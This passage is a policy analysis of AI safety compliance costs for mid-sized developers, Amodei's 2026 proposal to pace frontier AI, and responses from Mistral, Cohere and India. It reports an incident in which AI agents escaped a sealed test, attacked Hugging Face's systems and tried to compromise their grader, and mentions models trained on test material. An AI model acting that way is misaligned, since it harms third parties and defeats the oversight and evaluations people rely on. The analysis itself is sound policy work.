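| Outside audit, second level | $1 million or more | 0.005% | 0.25% | 5% |
| Outside audit, top two levels, per year | Several million dollars | 0.015% | 0.75% | 15% |

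A developer that paid for EU compliance, a lowest-level audit and $2 million of testing would spend just under $4 million. That is about 1% of revenue for a company of Mistral's size and nearly 20% for one with sales of $20 million. The items overlap a little because the EU estimate already includes an outside evaluation, but the total excludes weight security and the cost of starting a safety team. A developer that releases several covered models a year also pays some of these costs more than once.

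Based on these numbers, Mistral can afford its present safety duties. Safety rules would be ruinous only for much smaller companies, most of which fall below the thresholds. Skilled people may be harder to find than the money. Five specialists are 5% of the staff at Black Forest Labs, and other developers want to hire the same people.

The formula also leaves out what a developer gains from safety spending. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that this spending builds the trust on which adoption and foreign investment depend. They cite M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-payment service, whose security helped it spread. A developer could likewise recover part of F through wider adoption. Their other main example is a 2022 ransomware attack that cost Costa Rica about 2.4% of its annual GDP. Preventing such a loss benefits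 the country but does not repay the firm that pays for the testing.

### What a month's delay costs

Delay costs money even if the tests are free. A lowest-level audit takes a few weeks, and the next level takes months. A developer can shorten the wait by giving evaluators less time, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators already often get little time and limited access, which makes their work less rigorous. The developer can also keep training the model during the wait, as Mistral did between previewing and publishing Large 4, but then the evaluators are testing an outdated version.

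How much a month's delay matters depends on where the developer's money comes from. A company that spends $20 million a month more than it earns and has $120 million left can last six months. If it holds back its new model for a month, it uses up $20 million and a sixth of the time it has to find new investors. It may also have to accept worse terms from them. If it had planned to raise $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion before the new money, it would have sold 16.7% of the company. If a competitor releases a better model during that month and the valuation drops to $800 million, it has to sell 20% to raise the same sum.

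A company with $20 billion in steady annual revenue keeps selling its existing models while a new one is delayed. If the new model would have raised sales by 2%, a month's delay costs the company about $33 million, or less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. It can still pay for its next training run, but the smaller company might go out of business before it could do the same.

These figures are invented, and different ones would change the comparison. If a rule delayed every competitor by a month, the smaller company would keep its place in the rankings and might keep its valuation, but it would still use up cash. Mistral is less exposed to a delay now than it was before its recent €3 billion funding round.

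### Splitting compliance by market

A developer that sells in many countries could save money by meeting the strictest rules only where they apply. According to Schwab and colleagues, Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 that this is cheap for most AI. When the EU's data-protection law took effect, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had no reason to maintain weaker systems elsewhere. With AI, he argued, the trained model can stay the same everywhere and only the documents differ, so a developer can give European customers the full documentation and everyone else the minimum. He made an exception for frontier general-purpose models, because reducing their risks may eventually mean changing the models themselves.

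Schwab and colleagues contrast this with Iradukunda's October 2025 argument that companies that sign the EU's code will end up following it everywhere. Iradukunda reasons that the code's safety measures affect the whole model, so limiting them to Europe would require a separate European model, which would cost too much.

Whether a developer can limit a safety measure to the markets that require it depends on the duty. It can send risk reports, training summaries and incident notices to one regulator and not another. It pays for a test once, so it saves money only by leaving every market that requires the test. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, and so changes the model for everyone. A filter that checks users' requests before they reach the model falls between these cases. A company that runs its own service can switch the filter on in one country and off in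 another.

Open-weight developers have fewer ways to offer different versions in different markets, because they publish one set of weights and a user in São Paulo downloads the same file as a user in Berlin. Iradukunda's argument therefore fits Mistral better than it fits a company that sells only online access. American and Chinese developers can also delay or skip a European release, but Mistral would be abandoning its home market if it did the same.

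Even where only the documents differ, the cost may not be small for a small firm. If S is the cost of the safety work on the model itself, D the cost of one country's set of documents and n the number of countries with their own rules, then:

F = S + nD

If D is $400,000, close to The Future Society's figure for documentation and quality management, five separate sets cost $2 million. That is 0.01% of revenue for the firm earning $20 billion, 0.5% for the one earning $400 million and 10% for the one earning $20 million. Christoph's point that the documents cost little compared with the model is therefore true of frontier developers, whose training programmes cost hundreds of millions of dollars according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). It is much less true of a firm that spends a few million dollars on a training run.

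Separate compliance systems may also be hard to merge later. Schwab and colleagues report Christoph's warning that where official guidance is vague, firms build temporary systems around their own reading of the rules, and these become fixed as separate systems for each jurisdiction. Slaughter and May (2026) found in September that many of the issues that matter most to model providers were still unclear, even as the rules kept changing. The content of the rules is less of an obstacle to merging. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, bills on frontier AI in California, New York and other American states share core priorities with foreign rules, though the agreement is imperfect.

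### Mistral's own account

In a white paper on European AI policy, Mistral AI writes that legal uncertainty has complicated its contracts and customer relationships, and that fragmented and duplicated reporting burdens smaller companies disproportionately. It names seven overlapping EU laws, including the AI Act, the data-protection regulation and the cybersecurity rules. A single security breach might fall under several of them, each with its own form and deadline.

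The company asks for common templates, one platform for reporting incidents and an online portal that fills in part of the paperwork automatically. It wants the EU to define the systemic-risk threshold more clearly and to finish guidelines and standards before the rules that rely on them take effect. It also wants developers of general-purpose AI to have access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

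Mistral has an obvious interest in cheaper rules, so its account is weak evidence of the size of the burden, though better evidence of its source. The company complains mostly about duplicated paperwork, the nD in the formula, and much of the complaint concerns laws that have little to do with AI safety. These requests would leave the duty to test models in place. The white paper also proposes requiring verified reports on the environmental impact of AI systems from providers that want public contracts and have revenue above €500 million. Mistral's sales were well below that level in early 2026, so only larger competitors would have borne this cost at first.

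### Ways to lower the fixed cost

Public evaluators remove part of F. Schwab and colleagues find that Britain, Japan and Canada have built government bodies that test models themselves, with developers taking part by agreement. A developer still has to provide access and staff time, but it doesn't have to design the tests or employ specialists in fields such as virology. Singapore and India publish testing methods for others to apply, which saves a developer the design work but not the cost of running the tests. A public body would help most with uplift trials, since few small companies could recruit and supervise the subjects. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes running these trials through AI safety institutes.

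Shared test suites spread the cost of design over many users. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) mentions AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers twelve hazard categories. If ten developers split the cost of a $2 million suite equally, each pays $200,000. For a firm with $20 million in revenue, the cost falls from 10% of revenue to 1%. A firm with $20 billion in revenue saves less than 0.01% of revenue, so it has little financial reason to join, although it may well own the best tests.

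Sharing results would save money too. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run much the same tests on the same models, because most publish a single score without the underlying records. A common file format would let the next group start from those records. Shortening the tests is less promising. Researchers have cut the computing needed for older, fixed-question benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order, but the best reduction for tests of agents is a factor of about 2 to 3.5.

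A common reporting format would reduce nD. The EU code already has a standard form for documenting models, which the think tank interface describes. Christoph wants a similar form for safety tests, stating which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to draw out its abilities and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then judge whether a report written for Brussels was good enough, without ordering the tests again. The regulators would not need to agree on how safe a model has to be. The proposal also depends on qualified evaluators, who are in short supply.

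Brundage suggests pooling other work that small companies do badly alone, such as security research, anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws). Outside assessors could also join a company for a week every few months and report on its compliance themselves. They would know the code well from repeated visits, and a small firm would not have to train its own staff in the code.

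The more developers share a test, the more likely its questions are to end up in someone's training data, which lets a model score well without being safer. Private tests avoid this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to train on test material, and that auditors plant marked items to detect whether they have. Someone also has to keep writing new tests as the old ones become unreliable, so even a shared suite is a recurring expense.

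## How mid-sized developers answered the call to slow frontier AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that the leading developers deliberately slow the rate at which their models improve. This was a broader measure than safety tests and audits, which delay one release at a time. The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed the same day. Mistral and Cohere objected, although a slowdown that applied only to the leaders would have helped both catch up.

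### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second is an accident at OpenAI in July. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the proposal by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a sealed test. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and tried to compromise the system grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

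Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development was a change of mind. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, points out that in January Amodei still thought a slowdown was impossible because autocracies would carry on.

The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a permanent team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so the team could check how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout, but more slowly.

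Agreeing on limits is legally risky, because American antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. If a court finds that an agreement does nothing but limit output, the agreement is illegal whatever its motive. Otherwise, the court weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pact to slow down could look like a limit on output. It says joint spending on safety research would look much better if each company still set its own schedule. Amodei suggested in a footnote that the government could mediate, or waive antitrust restrictions.

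Commentators describe the antitrust waiver differently. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes it as a narrow waiver covering coordination on safety measures, while *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says it would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Smaller rivals have much more to fear from the second version, because two companies can hardly agree on a pace without telling each other when their next models are due. They could share a test for dangerous abilities without revealing those dates.

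Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to adopt the idea of independent evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct but the details needed work. In July, 1,224 of their companies' employees had already asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Their letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

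On 30 November Amodei published a second part with five principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they include independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic had already imposed a 14-day wait on itself, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security.

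### Whom it would bind

Amodei addresses his proposal to "frontier AI companies". When he discusses regulation, he specifies American ones, in a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes. The voluntary agreement would cover frontier developers in any democratic country. No French, Canadian, Japanese or Korean company is a frontier developer today, so on a plain reading the proposal would let companies in those countries continue at full speed.

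In June, Anthropic had proposed a framework that, according to The Decoder, would cover only developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Most mid-sized developers are well below both financial limits. Mistral is closer. It probably trains above 10^25 FLOP already, and with its growing sales and new funding it could soon pass either financial limit.

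Anthropic has also made its restraint conditional on other developers' restraint. According to a passage quoted by Lawfare, the company expects to slow down or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably do the same. Mensch has said publicly that Mistral is near the frontier. If Anthropic accepted that claim, it could refuse to slow down until Mistral did.

### What the developers said

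Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, first answered, "Don't pace". TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l’appello a rallentare di Amodei* explains this as the view of a company that is behind and counts every month of delay. On 29 September Mensch went further, telling CNBC that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mistral had no plans to slow down.

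Mensch acknowledged to CNBC that AI agents with many tools can do things nobody expects. Companies therefore need systems to contain them, he said, and Mistral supplies its customers with systems for monitoring agents. TecnoAndroid's *Mistral AI attacca OpenAI e Anthropic* sums up this position as containment, monitoring and continuous checks instead of a general slowdown.

On 8 October, Arthur Mensch gave a fuller account on French radio. ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) reports that he blamed the recent incidents on faulty design and supervision. He said that AI was still software that its operators could disconnect, and that the main risk was two or three companies controlling a technology behind much of the world's growth. According to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*, he added that companies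 that had spent so much on their models had an interest in limiting competition and in saying the technology was too dangerous for anyone else to deploy.

Mensch had made this argument before. In February, seven months before the essay, the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported that he had called warnings of catastrophe mostly a diversion and extreme risks science fiction. He said the greater danger was the influence of a few companies' chatbots on how people think and vote. His view is therefore not just a reaction to Amodei's proposal, though it may still be self-serving, because Mistral had the same competitors in February.

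Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, takes the risks more seriously but objects to the people who would manage them. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which he wrote and the company published the day after the essay, says that AI needs guardrails and that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. But it calls the proposed coordination a cartel. Two days later, Gomez told an investment summit in Toronto that the request to loosen antitrust rules should raise red flags. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he wanted the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry and with global coordination.

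Gomez's main example is the credit-rating business. In 1975 the American securities regulator needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules and gave three firms official status, but it published no criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three such firms, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. Gomez expects a similar outcome for AI evaluators if regulators recognise only a few of them and developers pay for the evaluations.

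The payment part of this comparison fits some evaluators better than others. METR, which Amodei names as an example, says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative objects that part of METR's funding comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which is much closer to the arrangement Gomez describes. A regulator could deal with both problems without dropping the evaluators, by publishing its criteria for them and paying them from a levy.

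Hugging Face, whose systems the OpenAI agents had attacked, rejected a slowdown but endorsed embedded evaluators. These positions are compatible because evaluators' findings are useful to competitors and the public whether or not anyone has agreed to slow down. Embedded evaluators can see how fast a laboratory is improving its models, which outsiders cannot do because a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* puts it.

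Black Forest Labs complained about "arbitrary thresholds", disputing where duties begin. Sakana AI in Japan and LG, the internet company Naver and the start-up Upstage in South Korea appear not to have responded publicly to the essay. Their silence could mean that they agree, that they expect the rules never to apply to them, or that they would rather not quarrel with companies whose models they use.

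### Whether a slowdown freezes the ranking

The usual complaint from companies that are behind is that a slowdown fixes everyone in place. Suppose that the leader scores 100 on some test of ability, the follower scores 76, and each gains 4 points a month. The follower needs six months to reach the leader's present score, so it is six months behind. The time it takes to draw level is:

months to catch up = gap in points ÷ (follower's monthly gain − leader's monthly gain)

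If only the leader halves its pace, the follower closes the gap by 2 points a month and catches up after 12 months, when both score 124. If both halve their pace, the gap stays at 24 points, but the follower's lag in time doubles to 12 months because it gains points half as fast.

In this example the two companies improve at the same rate, so their ranking would stay the same with or without the slowdown. The complaint that a slowdown freezes the ranking is stronger if the follower was gaining on the leader beforehand.

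| Case | Leader's monthly gain | Follower's monthly gain | Gap after a year | Follower catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pace | 4 | 4 | 24 | Never |
| Equal pace, only the leader halves | 2 | 4 | 0 | After 12 months |
| Equal pace, both halve | 2 | 2 | 24 | Never |
| Follower faster | 4 | 6 | 0 | After 12 months |
| Follower faster, both halve | 2 | 3 | 12 | After 24 months |
| Leader faster | 6 | 4 | 48 | Never |
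| Leader faster, both halve | 3 | 2 | 36 | Never |
| Leader faster, only the leader halves | 3 | 4 | 12 | After 24 months |

Mensch believes that Mistral is moving faster than its American rivals. He told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large", and said in October that Mistral was only a few months from catching up. If he is right, a slowdown for everybody would double the time Mistral needs to catch up. But by Amodei's account of recursive self-improvement, the company with the best model also has the best help in building the next one, so the leaders should be pulling away. Even a slowdown that covered Mistral would then leave it less far behind than no slowdown would. A follower that accepted this account would have a commercial reason to want a limit on recursive self-improvement.

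The evidence for Mensch's "few months" is thin. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* says that, on preliminary results, Mistral Large 4 could compete with Chinese open models on several tasks but did not yet match the best American systems. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Mistral is probably behind by a similar amount, since Large 4 scores about the same as the best Chinese open model on coding agents.

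Chinese developers also complicate the picture of one leader and one follower. Suppose that the American companies and Mistral all halve their pace under an agreement among democracies, while a Chinese rival that starts level with Mistral at 76 goes on gaining 4 points a month. After a year the Chinese model scores 124 and Mistral's scores 100. Mistral is no further behind the American leader, but it is now 24 points behind the competitor its customers are most likely to choose instead. DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează* reports that the German search engine Ecosia has already dropped Mistral for Chinese models, which halved its costs and improved performance overall.

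A slowdown by one leading developer does little to help the companies behind it. If Anthropic's six-week delay pushed back all its later models by the same amount, a company six months behind Anthropic would then be four and a half months behind. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those companies compete with whichever model is best, so they gain only if every leader slows down.

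### Why a follower might refuse a slowdown that helps it

Mistral and Cohere would benefit most if all the leaders slowed down and nobody else did, but they may doubt that the limits would stay confined to the leaders. Mistral tells its investors that it will reach the frontier, and if it does, rules for frontier developers will apply to it. A limit based on what a model can do would apply to Mistral even sooner. Holland & Knight gives the example of requiring any model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate to pass set alignment tests before development continues. A follower would face the same tests perhaps a year after the leader, with less money to pay for them. Mensch may oppose the rules now because of how they would affect the company he expects Mistral to be in 2028.

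The worry about collusion is more complicated, because collusion among the largest developers could help or hurt smaller ones. When a cartel only restricts its own output, companies outside it usually gain, since customers turn to them. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to improve their models more slowly, Cohere would find it easier to compete. But Cohere would lose if the three also wrote safety standards that banks and ministries required of every supplier, because the standards would suit the companies that wrote them. The rating agencies in Gomez's example did their damage in this second way, through an official status that newcomers could not obtain.

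Competition officials share some of the concern. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Huijts's *Pacing Frontier AI Models* finds that coordination could breach EU competition law if it restricted innovation or disadvantaged new entrants, but that careful talks on common safety standards may be possible.

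These opinions do not settle whether a real pacing agreement would be legal. A 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity already gives officials a model for sharing technical information about threats, but it does not cover agreements on pace or release dates. Kanter's remark is therefore a good answer to the narrow version of the waiver but does not address the broad one.

Some companies outside the frontier depend on the leaders' models. Sakana's Fugu Ultra runs on them, so if those models improve half as fast, much of its progress slows. Others may learn from the leaders less directly, by copying published methods or training on stronger models' answers. Suppose the follower in the first example gains 2 of its 4 monthly points from its own work and the other 2 from the leader, because it picks up half of whatever the leader gains. When the leader slows from 4 points a month to 2, the follower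 slows from 4 to 3. It then closes the gap by only 1 point a month and needs 24 months to catch up instead of 12.

Accepting the case for a slowdown could also hurt the business of developers that publish model weights, because if the next generation of models is dangerous enough to delay, people will soon ask why anyone is allowed to download one. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that in August Cohere signed an open letter, which Nvidia's chief executive had shared, in favour of open-weight models, and said that the technology would otherwise become a means of "tech oligarchy control". Mensch's view that the risks are exaggerated helps Mistral defend releasing open models as well as developing them quickly.

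### Investors and national champions

Mistral raised its €3 billion partly to train larger models, so a chief executive who then called for slower training would have had to explain what the money was for. FrenchWeb's *Avec 3 milliards d'euros, MISTRAL change de métier* lists several public or publicly backed investors in the round, including Bpifrance (the French state's investment bank), Luxembourg, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission helped set up. Samsung led the round, and Nvidia, whose chips a slowdown would leave idle, also took part. FrenchWeb calculates that the new investors together received less than 14.3% of the company, so the public investors cannot have gained control through this round.

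Canada's stake in Cohere is part of a wider policy of national champions, companies that a state supports because it wants a domestic supplier. Fortune (2026) quotes Gomez in June as saying governments "have to back champions" and not spread their bets. Canada and Germany had signed a declaration on AI and launched an alliance for sovereign technology in February. In April, Cohere presented its purchase of the German developer Aleph Alpha as a way to put the alliance into commercial practice.

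The German government plans to help create at least three leading European AI laboratories by 2030, according to DCNews. Ministers who have promised that will find it hard to support a slowdown that applies to European companies. They could support one for American companies alone, which would help Germany reach its target without slowing its own companies. In September, however, top EU leaders backed building applications on foreign models instead of pursuing the most advanced ones. Mensch called that a "total trap", because Washington or Beijing could cut off access.

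A state that owns shares in a developer loses money if a safety rule delays the developer's next model, and the same state may write that rule. The financial conflict of interest is small, since C$1.6 billion is a minor item in Canada's budget and a catastrophe would cost far more. The political conflict is probably larger, because a minister can campaign on a successful national company but not on an accident that did not happen. State backing can also make safety easier, because a shareholder can ask for test results that an ordinary regulator would have to go to court to get.

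### The regulatory-capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them against competitors. George Stigler set out the classic version of the theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, arguing that industries usually acquire their regulation. A few large companies each stand to gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they pay for lobbyists and experts. Many other people each lose a little from the rule, and most of them never hear about it.

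Critics of pacing make two arguments from this theory. The American Conservative expects heavy regulation to kill new companies, because only established ones can afford to comply. This fixed-cost problem arises only if the rules apply to new companies. Anthropic's June framework would exempt them, and a cost that falls only on the leaders helps everyone else. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, makes the other argument, which applies even if new companies are exempt. Freedom Bunker reports his view that rules aimed only at the frontier laboratories would still let those laboratories write the rules and keep others out. A company can be exempt for years, then grow large enough to be covered and have to pass a test its competitors designed.

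Amodei rejected the general charge in August, before the essay. He said that it depends on what the regulation consists of, and that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). Parts of his second essay are hard to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the rules. An incumbent seeking protection would normally ask for a single national law and immunity for companies that obey it.

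This evidence is useful but limited. Amodei could sincerely want strict rules and still run the company that benefits from them. Anthropic also gave up relatively little. Puel calls its first unilateral measures modest. The six-week delay was a larger sacrifice, but it came when the company was already among the leaders.

Some of the strongest support for slowing down comes from people with no frontier model to protect. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a research group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Amodei asks for too little. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, so the United States should pause AI research and try hard to negotiate an international deal. Representative Greg Casar has proposed a law against AI too powerful for humans to control. Neither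 proposal would protect Anthropic's position, and Casar's would outlaw the product the leading companies are trying to build.

Motives are a poor guide to who is right, because everyone in this debate has one. Amodei, whose company is ahead, and Mensch, whose company is behind, each recommend the policy that suits their own position. Their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

Mensch's charge of negligence supports half of Amodei's plan, because if American laboratories ran careless tests and lost control of their agents, outsiders should be inside those laboratories checking the tests. The charge counts against the other half, slowing down, because a careless company needs better containment and a slowdown doesn't supply it. Amodei answers that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so they cannot all be the fault of one careless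 company. Mensch could reply that a whole industry can be careless. The disagreement depends on whether containment keeps working as agents get better at escaping. The July accident is a bad sign, because OpenAI had put those agents in a sealed environment.

His claim that operators can always disconnect their systems is true of a model that runs on its owner's servers. It is less reassuring about Mistral's own open-weight models, because no one can switch off every copy.

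Mensch's argument about concentration is stronger. Having two or three companies supply most advanced AI would be dangerous, whatever one thinks about agents escaping. But slowing only the leaders would reduce concentration, so his argument concerns how to design the rules, not whether to slow down. A model of an AI race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, helps explain why he still refuses. In one of its outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. This ends when the laggard comes to believe that a catastrophe would be damaging, not when its supply of chips shrinks. The model was designed for countries, but Mensch, who calls extinction scenarios meaningless, behaves as its laggard would.

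Gomez and Amodei both support regulation, so they disagree less than the word "cartel" implies. Gomez wants public rules coordinated between countries. Amodei calls regulation the most effective way to pace frontier AI development and has asked Congress for a law. If a public agency set the limits, companies would not need to agree on them among themselves, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

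They differ over what to do until such a law passes. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's argument that companies should work together on voluntary standards in the meantime, because legislation is slow and AI advances quickly. The first result came in October, when the White House and some leading laboratories published a voluntary commitment. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* lists its four promises: internal controls, a team to run them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. None of them limits how fast a company may improve its models. Each laboratory also chooses its own auditor, the part of the rating-agency system that Gomez had warned about.

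## How emerging economies and their developers answer

No Indian company trains models near the frontier, so Amodei's proposal would bind none of them. When reporters asked India's IT ministry whether the country would slow down, unnamed sources there replied on 21 September that India was "not at the frontier end of it" and had no reason to pause its research, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They said the danger came from frontier models, while India had always intended to build applications and models for its own people.

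The ministry sources were stricter about accidents. Companies in India must already report cyber incidents, and the sources said this includes incidents in which AI agents act beyond their tasks. The ministry is tightening the deadlines for these reports and the rules on what they must contain. A few days earlier, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, had said that AI needs regulation, mainly to protect users. He also said it is harder to imagine how to make AI safe than how to make a physical technology such as nuclear power safe.

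India therefore accepts reporting as a safety obligation but refuses delay. Reporting is much cheaper, because a company that has no accidents has almost nothing to report, while a delay costs money even if the model turns out to be harmless.

### The reasoning behind the refusal

The ministry argues that the risk arises elsewhere, in the companies that train the strongest models. In CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*, Ravi Venkatesan, founder of the Institute for Human Flourishing, an Indian research institute, adds that restraint at home would not stop foreign firms from selling AI to Indian customers and would only keep Indian firms and workers from the gains. For most of India's workforce, he says, "the risk is too little diffusion, not too much".

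A rough calculation shows why restraint at home looks pointless. If accidents with advanced AI cost India an expected $1 billion a year, and training in India accounted for a thousandth of the risk, stopping all of that training would save the country $1 million a year, far less than it would lose. Small polluters can't use this argument so easily, because together they produce a large share of the world's emissions, whereas countries that train only modest models probably account for little of the risk from frontier training, even together.

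The last step in Venkatesan's argument is about adoption, which Amodei did not propose to slow. An Indian hospital could go on introducing AI as fast as it liked while Anthropic trained its next model more slowly. The hospital would eventually have a weaker model than it otherwise would, which is a real loss but a much smaller one than going without AI.

The worry about adoption is older than the pacing debate. In *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, LaForge (2024) wrote that countries with advanced AI industries mainly fear misuse, while developing countries fear "missed use", or missing out on what AI could do for farming, health and schooling. He expected pauses and licensing to protect large companies in rich countries from newcomers elsewhere. He wanted the world to give both fears equal weight.

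Falling behind is an immediate danger for India's technology industry. IT services and outsourced office work brought in about $315 billion in the 2026 financial year, and foreign companies' own centres in India employ 2.36 million people. Achyuta Ghosh of the advisory firm HFS Research told CNA that clients already expect faster work at lower cost. If Indian suppliers don't provide it, clients may move to foreign competitors or do the work themselves with AI.

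It is harder to say whether workers as a whole face too little AI. Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, a think tank, points out that India's main labour-force survey was not designed to show how AI is changing particular occupations. She expects the first sign of trouble to be fewer openings for graduates, long before mass unemployment. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an AI training firm, would let general adoption continue but slow it in hiring, credit, welfare, healthcare and workplace surveillance, where mistakes can permanently harm people.

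Adoption also depends on safety. Free Press Journal's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* argues that neglecting safety can hinder adoption, since failures get more serious as systems act more independently. Financial Express' *AI ambition needs guardrails* also puts adoption first but calls for independent evaluation and common safety standards. A government that put adoption first would therefore have good reason to fund testing.

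### What the IndiaAI Mission can train

The IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for building up domestic AI, has a budget of about ₹104 billion (a little over $1 billion). It has chosen 20 proposals for Indian models to support, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones. Kumari reports in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* that by July 2026 the mission had approved 237 projects and allocated 9.3 million hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models.

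These figures support the ministry's claim that India is behind the frontier. In the EU's worked example, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. At that rate, 9.3 million hours come to roughly 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That would be enough for one training run above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but only a sixth of what a run at California's threshold needs. Mistral's cluster, if it holds about 7,000 H100s, could do the same amount of computing in eight weeks. The mission also divides its hours among many projects, and some of those hours may be on weaker chips.

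Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up and the best known of the supported developers, now plans a model with a trillion parameters. Even that model might not reach the EU threshold. The Indian Express' *Sarvam releases open-weight models debuted at AI Summit* (2026) reports that Sarvam's existing models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the new model had 40 billion active parameters, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold. It would also use nearly 30% of the hours the mission had allocated by July.

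India's position could change quickly if private investors build what they have announced. In The Indian Express' *The verdict on whether India has game in AI* (2026), technology investor Rajan Anandan puts the AI infrastructure spending announced since February at more than $400 billion. The total includes projects by Google and Amazon as well as Indian groups such as Reliance, Adani and Tata. Much of the computing capacity will presumably serve foreign customers, but with that much of it in the country, India could not claim for long that it lacks the means to train a frontier model.

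### What Indian developers say

Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar agrees with the ministry that India should not slow down, but he thinks AI is already dangerous. "This is a weapon system now," he told a conference on 26 September. He said India should "accelerate the pace of AI" and build its own "defence layer" because rogue actors will use the technology, according to Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks*. He added that things could go wrong without regulation. Mensch, by contrast, opposes a slowdown partly because he thinks the dangers are exaggerated.

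Kumar is right that a country can't wait for an attack before learning to defend itself, but that doesn't mean India should speed up everything. Defending a bank or a power grid requires people who can find flaws, software to monitor AI agents, and access to strong models for testing. A larger language model for Indian users helps with only some of this, although Sarvam has named cybersecurity as an area for future models.

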